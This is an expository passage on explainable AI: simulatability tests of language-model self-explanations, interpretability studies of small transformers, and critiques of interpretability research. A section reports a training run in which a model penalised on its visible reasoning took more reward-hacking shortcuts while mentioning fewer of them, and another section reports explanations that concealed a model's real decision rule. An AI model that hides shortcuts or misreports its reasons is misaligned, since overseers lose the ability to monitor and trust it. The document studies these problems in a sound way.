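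Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well their predictors, built from explanations, forecast the real outcomes. For datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, they used the AUC, as Caruana and colleagues had for pneumonia.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
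| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |
| Same score for every case | 0.500 |

Given 1,000 random pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case, the black box would rank about 917 correctly, the additive model 900 and the SHAP predictor 895. The AUC depends only on ranking, so a model that halved every patient's predicted risk would keep the same AUC, although its probabilities would be badly wrong.

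Selbæk and Hammer think these results lean against Rudin. The black box predicts best, and its SHAP explanation recovers nearly as much as the additive model does, so people can keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would have shown them. But the results also support Rudin, because the black box beats the additive model mainly by using interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. An explanation that adds up separate effects can't convey interactions, as Selbæk and Hammer say, so it leaves out the part of the black box that accounts for the extra 17 pairs. For someone who only needs a readable account, the directly fitted additive model is slightly more accurate than the SHAP predictor, and its separate effects describe it exactly.

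A readable model doesn't have to be purely additive. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues included some interactions and remained readable. A model of that kind might close some of the gap, but the study that measured it didn't test one. Whether 17 more correct pairs in 1,000 justify using a black box depends on what is at stake and on whether anyone has a right to know how the decision was made.

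The scores also don't show whether an explanation names the inputs that the model uses. In the copying model, the interventional shares give x₁ an effect of 0.5 when it is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0, and give x₂ no effect. The conditional shares give each input an effect of 0.25 when it is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0. Added to the average of 0.5, either set reproduces the output exactly in every case that occurs. They differ only in cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the interventional shares correctly give 1 and the conditional shares give 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Similarly, on the real data, the scores of two versions of SHAP for tree models, one interventional and one conditional, differed by only 0.0004. Selbæk and Hammer found this reassuring because it meant that the choice of version had not decided their results, but it also means that an applicant couldn't use the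 score to tell which version to trust about her postcode.

Finally, a computer made all the predictions. Selbæk and Hammer note that an explanation that spread its effects over forty inputs could score very well and still be useless to the person who has to read it.

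## Whether an explanation of a model must help predict the model

The simulation claim is that an explanation of a model is good only if it helps someone predict what the model will do. This is a stricter standard than Selbæk and Hammer's test, in which a computer rebuilt a model's outputs from explanations that a person might find useless.

The claim appeals to people who worry that explanations are easy to accept and hard to refute. Saliency maps, for example, can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Predictions provide a way to test such explanations. If a lending model supposedly rejected an applicant because of her income, someone who has read this explanation should be better at guessing whether the model would approve a similar applicant who earns more. Running the model then shows whether the guess was right. If readers of the explanation guess no better than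 people who never saw it, either the explanation is wrong or they can't use it.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

A high score for simulatability may owe nothing to the explanation. Anyone who knows that a model called one patient healthy will guess that it calls a very similar patient healthy, and will often be right. Researchers therefore measure the same observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

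simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

A gain of five percentage points means more to an observer who was already right 90 percent of the time than to one who was right half the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

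Suppose an observer predicts 70 of a model's 100 answers correctly without explanations and 80 with them. The gain is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The largest possible gain was 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. A score of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate.

The score is a net figure. An observer who goes from 70 to 80 correct predictions out of 100 may have corrected 10 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 25 and made 15 new ones. In the second case, the explanations caused 15 of the observer's 20 final mistakes.

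### Language models that explain their own answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer a question and then write an explanation of the answer. The explanation may sound sensible without describing how the model reached the answer, since these models learn to produce plausible text on almost any subject. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 of them, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, in four steps:

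1. Ask a model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Choose a similar question, such as one about a patient who differs only in age.
3. Ask a second language model, the predictor, how the first will answer the changed question. The predictor sees the original question and answer, and makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
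4. Put the changed question to the first model and see which predictions were right.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who quit, personal income, a bank's marketing calls and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Five language models served as predictors.

The result of such a test depends heavily on how researchers change the questions. If they alter one detail at a time, they can't tell whether an explanation captures how details combine. If they insert random words or let a program invent changes, they may describe medically impossible patients. If they make large changes, the new answer may depend on information that the explanation doesn't contain. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that a hummingbird weighs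 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would need to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill. For most of the datasets, Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by using pairs of real records that differed in at most two features.

This choice also makes it harder for an explanation to pass the test by naming a feature that only correlates with the one the model uses. For the earlier copying model, an explanation that names x₂ instead of x₁ predicts perfectly on ordinary data but fails on a pair of cases that differ only in x₁. Any such pairs in the data will be among the pairs of nearly identical records.

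Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gain from 11 to 37 percent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Explanations helped most with diabetes, where the normalised gain averaged 43 percent, and least with the moral dilemmas, where it averaged 6 percent. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models wrote more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

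Part of the remaining error was unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently at different times can't be predicted perfectly. For two of the models, the researchers estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 78 percent and 91 percent, respectively. The gain from the explanations was about 35 percent for both, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

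### Whether the model knows something an outsider doesn't

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped, whichever model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The table shows the normalised gain, averaged over the three best models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanations | Another model's explanations |
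|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the outside model was the stronger of the two. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. The consistency of the difference supports this, but explanations from outside models, which saw only the question and the answer, still provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit. Perhaps the outside models guessed the real reasons, since models trained on similar text may reason similarly. Or perhaps a plausible reason for an answer is usually a fair guide to similar cases, whether or not it was the model's reason. Either way, most of a high simulatability score can come from a source without access to the model's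 reasoning, so the score alone is weak evidence that an explanation reports that reasoning.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the model's next answer wrong after reading it. Between about 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model, with rates of 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model and around 7 percent for leading models.

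In one case, researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that going straight would kill the women. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the model to choose going straight again, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. Both answers fit a rule of sparing the women, which the explanation did not mention. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

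Mayne and colleagues think the explanations mislead mostly because the models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. Concealed bias does not seem to be the usual cause. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled more often if the changed question altered a person's education or occupation, but not if it altered race, sex or age.

They also note that the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons in these tests, and that an average score can't guarantee safety in the worst case.

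### When training penalises the explanation

An incentive can arise by accident. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour such as reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

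If the 26 percent rise means that 100 shortcuts became 126, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention fell from about 89 to about 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have wrongly thought that the model was taking fewer of them overall.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

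Google did not measure simulatability, but its finding is relevant because training can make a model's explanations look better while making them less useful to people trying to predict the model. Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding models during training for explanations that improve prediction. Unlike under Google's penalty, a model that hid its shortcuts would lose reward whenever the changed questions gave it an opportunity to take one. This method would work less well if the questions never provided that opportunity.

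### A pattern that predicts the rule it hinders

Researchers can also look for explanations inside a network, without relying on what it writes. In this work, called mechanistic interpretability, they try to find out which parts of a network do what. A common test is ablation, which means disabling a part and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether they could predict from a network's insides how it would treat unfamiliar inputs.

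They trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- *Equal count*: a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- *Nested*: the counts must also be equal at the end, but reading from the left, there may never be more closing brackets than opening ones.

The string (()) passes both tests, and )) fails both. The string ())(() passes the first test but fails the second. It has three brackets of each kind, but its first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening one. The training data contained no strings like this. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of strings, but they classified the unfamiliar ones differently. Some followed the nested rule, some only counted brackets, and a few used only the first bracket.

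In a transformer, components called attention heads set how much weight to give each earlier position in the text. Li and colleagues examined the heads at the end of each familiar string. In some networks, a head gave clearly different weights to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones than to other positions. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nested rule on unfamiliar strings, so the pattern predicted behaviour the researchers had not yet observed.

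Then they tested whether the pattern caused the behaviour, by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with heads that had always given more weight to the offending positions became worse at applying the nested rule, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply it. But the more common type of head had switched between favouring and avoiding the offending positions, depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads became better at applying the nested rule once the pattern was gone, so the pattern had been hindering the rule even though it was a sign of it.

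Similarly, fires attended by more fire engines tend to do more damage, because bigger fires need more engines, even though the engines reduce the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the nested rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Another experiment used 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model must move "does" to the front and leave "do" in place. Again, an attention pattern predicted which rule a model would follow on new kinds of sentences, but removing the pattern hardly changed the model's behavior.

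Li and colleagues defend their approach as instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe hidden reality. The pattern is enough for people who only want to know which networks to trust with unfamiliar inputs, just as a falling barometer is enough for someone deciding whether to sail. But the pattern would mislead an engineer who tried to improve a network by strengthening it. The researchers also based their predictions on large groups of small networks whose possible rules they knew in advance. People who study a single commercial model have no such group to compare it with.

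The results also raise a problem for causal tests. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who ran this ablation on familiar strings alone would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues infer that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

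### Claims about a network's insides that can turn out wrong

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for more than Li's test. They argue that a claim about how a network works must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong. It must also be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in other runs and on slightly different data. And it must be predictive, so that researchers can use it to tell in advance what the network will do in new conditions.

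One of their examples shows why a good fit to the available data is not enough. Spanish marks the gender of nouns, so a program that translates "the doctor" must choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one unit in the network is active whenever the program chooses the masculine. The unit might represent "doctor", in which case the program would wrongly use the masculine for female doctors too. Or it might represent "male", in which case the program is using the masculine correctly. Both interpretations match every training sentence, but they make different predictions for a sentence about a male teacher or a female doctor, so only sentences of this kind can show which is right.

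Their real example concerns sparse autoencoders, which are programs that break a network's activity down into thousands of "features" in the hope that each stands for one concept. Using text in the format of a conversation, researchers studying a chat model identified a feature that seemed to represent refusing a request. The finding did not generalise when they gave the same model ordinary text from the web, so the explanation "this feature is refusal" was too broad. The narrower claim that the feature represents refusal in conversations could still be true, but anyone who relied on the feature to monitor the model elsewhere would have been mistaken.

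Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods against their three requirements: sparse autoencoders, attention patterns, concept bottleneck models and probes. Concept bottleneck models first identify concepts chosen by human experts and then base their answer on them. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activity.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
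|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

None of the four meets all three requirements. These are the researchers' own judgments, not experimental results. The row for attention patterns looks too harsh, given that Li and colleagues used such patterns to predict behaviour on unseen strings. How well a method does may depend on whether researchers use it to illustrate a story or to commit to a forecast.

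### Predicting without explaining

The simulation claim makes help with prediction necessary for a good explanation, but not sufficient. People who use simulatability to score explanations still treat a high score as a good sign, so it matters how someone could get one without explaining anything. Zerilli pointed out that running a copy of the model gives perfect predictions but no insight. The attention heads that hindered the nested rule led to useful predictions but also to the wrong idea of what the heads do.

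In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps, layer by layer.

Suppose a network adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. One explanation is that it keeps a running total: 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. Another is that it uses the formula

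n(n + 1)/2

The formula and the running total both give 5,050 for *n* = 100, and they agree for every other *n*. If the network keeps a running total, the formula predicts all its outputs but misdescribes how it gets them. Tests that change only the input cannot reveal this. A researcher who can edit the network's internal state can wait until it has added the numbers up to 60, when the total is 1,830, and add 10 to the total. The running-total explanation implies that the final answer will be 5,060. The formula has no running total to change, so it cannot be used to predict the result of this experiment.

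In this example, the better explanation is the one that correctly predicts the result of the intervention, so explanation and prediction are not fully separate. The example shows that predicting a model's answers to new questions is only one kind of prediction, and that explanations of a model's inner workings need to pass tests of another kind.

### Explaining without helping anyone predict

A good explanation that doesn't help anyone predict the model would refute the simulation claim. Suppose a bank's model rejects every application. After seeing 50 rejections, an observer predicts "reject" each time and is always right. Somebody then explains that the model ignores its inputs. The observer's accuracy can't rise, so the gain is zero and the normalised gain is 0/0, which is undefined. But the explanation is true, and it matters to an applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt and reapply.

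A defender of the explanation can reasonably reply that it would have helped someone who had not already worked out the pattern. The measured gain depends on what the observer knew beforehand, so a low gain doesn't always show that an explanation is bad.

Whether an explanation improves prediction also depends on the test questions. Suppose observers must predict how the classifier described earlier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, will label 100 photographs. In 90 of them the wolves are in snow and the huskies are not, and in the other ten it is the reverse. People who think that the classifier recognises the animals will predict 90 answers correctly. People who know about the snow will predict all 100, for a normalised gain of 1. If instead every wolf is in snow and no husky is, both groups will predict all 100, and the explanation, though still true, will not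 improve prediction. The simulation claim is plausible only if the test includes cases where the explanation changes people's predictions.

A true explanation can also be too complicated to use. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares large models to three bodies, such as stars, moving under one another's gravity. Newton's equations describe their motion exactly, but nobody has a general formula for their later positions, which must be calculated in small steps. Similarly, a list of all a network's weights is a true and complete description of it, but nobody could use the list to predict a single answer without doing the whole calculation.

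Shortening the description loses information, and Sarkar argues that larger models lose more because readers can absorb only a limited amount. A page of text has to cover far more in a model with 175 billion weights, like the largest version of GPT-3, than in the pneumonia network, which had about 600. The weights alone would satisfy the simulation claim if the "someone" were a computer, but not if it were a doctor. Anyone making the claim therefore has to specify who must be able to predict the model.

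Everyday explanations seem to need much less. Sarkar mentions an employee who explains that he was late because his bus was cancelled and he had to walk. This hardly helps his manager predict when he will arrive next month. But it implies that he would have been on time if the bus had run, and the manager can compare his arrival times on days with and without cancellations. A modest explanation may support only a limited prediction, and the simulation claim leaves open how much help is enough.

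### Whether looking inside a network yields forecasts

Some critics doubt that research on networks' internals will ever predict much. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay posted online in November 2022, bases its case on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's motion is not irreducible, because astronomers can calculate the planet's position millions of years ahead. The essay argues that ecosystems and brains are irreducible, and that very advanced AI systems interacting with their surroundings probably will be too. If so, the most efficient way to predict such a system is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it.

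The essay allows that simple models can make rough predictions. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but a simple law relates its pressure to its temperature. Such predictions are limited, and according to the essay, studying a network's individual circuits probably won't provide them in time to be useful. It cites the Human Brain Project, which spent $1.6 billion trying to simulate the brain from its parts and, by the essay's account, failed.

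Several readers replied that rough predictions are often the ones that matter. One, Erik, gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Nobody can predict its next move without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, people might learn from a network's internals whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, even if they can't predict each of its actions. Another reader, Beth, observed that we predict people quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge, even though brains are as complicated as anything the essay discusses.

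Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, argued that researchers should have more success with networks than with brains because they can read every weight and signal exactly, change any of them, and repeat an experiment on identical copies. The essay's author granted many of these points but still doubted that predictions based on a network's internals would hold in unfamiliar surroundings. Another reply said that whether a system has predictive shortcuts is a matter of degree, and that sciences differ widely, with chemistry doing well and ecology badly. This seems right, and it is hard to know in advance which of them the study of networks will resemble.

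*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the more practical complaint that this research mostly explains discoveries people have already made by other means. For example, researchers found by measuring performance that language models suddenly become better at continuing a repeated sequence partway through training. Looking inside the models showed that certain attention heads appeared at the same time, but it did not predict the jump. The essay invites counterexamples to its complaint.

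Researchers have now made a few forecasts from a network's internals. The bracket study is a small-scale example, and Li and colleagues mention another from 2026, in which Wes Gurnee's group inspected a language model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way it would fail, and confirmed the prediction by constructing a kind of visual illusion for the model. These cases show that such forecasts are possible, but they are too few to show that forecasts from internals are better or take less work than forecasts made by testing the model's behaviour.

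### Predicting failures directly

If the purpose of explaining a model is to know what it will do, one might skip the explanation and try to predict its behaviour directly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a field of research devoted to such prediction. On this view, when a delivery robot fails to arrive, the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether someone can explain it afterwards.

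The proposal is to predict whether a system will succeed or be safe, not necessarily what it will do. Its main illustration has six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 percent. One fails on winding roads, so a passenger can look at a map and decide whether to use it. Another fails in no discernible pattern. The first is more useful, even though both would get the same score on a standard accuracy test.

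In one study that the paper describes, researchers used four versions of GPT-3 to convert data from one format to another. Without having to explain how GPT-3 worked, they trained a separate random forest to estimate, from the details of a task and of the GPT-3 version, whether the answer would be correct. They then refused every task with an estimated chance of success below 1 percent. This avoided 46 percent of the failures but lost 1.5 percent of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55 percent on all tasks to 69 percent on those that remained.

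A model's output can be easy to predict even when it is hard to predict whether that output will be correct. For example, a model that rates every pneumonia patient as low risk is trivial to simulate, but predicting where it will be wrong requires knowing which patients will die, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve. Simple, readable models may therefore still fail unpredictably. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model usually cares more about its errors than about its outputs, and the simulation claim covers only the outputs.

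The random forest learns from GPT-3's past successes and failures, so its estimates may no longer hold if people start using GPT-3 for a new kind of task. Cox would have recognised this weakness. People can't tell from the estimates when to stop trusting them, but an explanation of why GPT-3 fails at certain tasks might help them tell.

### Other standards for explanations

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging research on networks' internals by the decisions it makes possible. They ask researchers to say exactly what someone should do differently because of a finding, and then to show that doing it works. In one of their examples, researchers estimated which recorded demonstrations had helped or harmed a robot's learning, then left out the harmful ones and matched or exceeded the best earlier results with only 33 percent of the data. The researchers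 had to predict correctly that removing certain examples would improve the robot, though they didn't have to predict its individual movements. This standard therefore also tests explanations by the results of a change.

It is also demanding because an explanation is judged against methods that explain nothing. Orgad and colleagues report that when people want to steer a language model's behaviour, rewording the instructions or training the model further often works better than methods based on its internals. An explanation could therefore be true and still be less useful than either. Orgad and colleagues accept that purely exploratory research has value, and do not ask every study to lead to action immediately.

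In their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi look to the philosophy of science for reasons to prefer one explanation over another, and compare methods of studying networks by a set of "explanatory virtues". Prediction and compression both matter on their account. People understand a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the old observations or predict new ones. A shorter description is not always enough, since a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

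The network that adds up numbers shows why prediction can't replace such standards. A table of the correct sums for every *n* up to 1,000 predicts the network perfectly over that range, as do the formula and the running total. The table is much longer than the others and is no help when n = 1,001. The formula is the shortest, but the running total is what the network computes. The formula is therefore the best choice for anticipating the network's answers, while repairing the network requires knowing about the running total.

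Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn when they learn to handle new cases correctly. Nobody has shown that this holds for the largest models. If it is false, some networks will have true explanations that no person can follow, and people who rely on them will have only forecasts of when the networks will fail.
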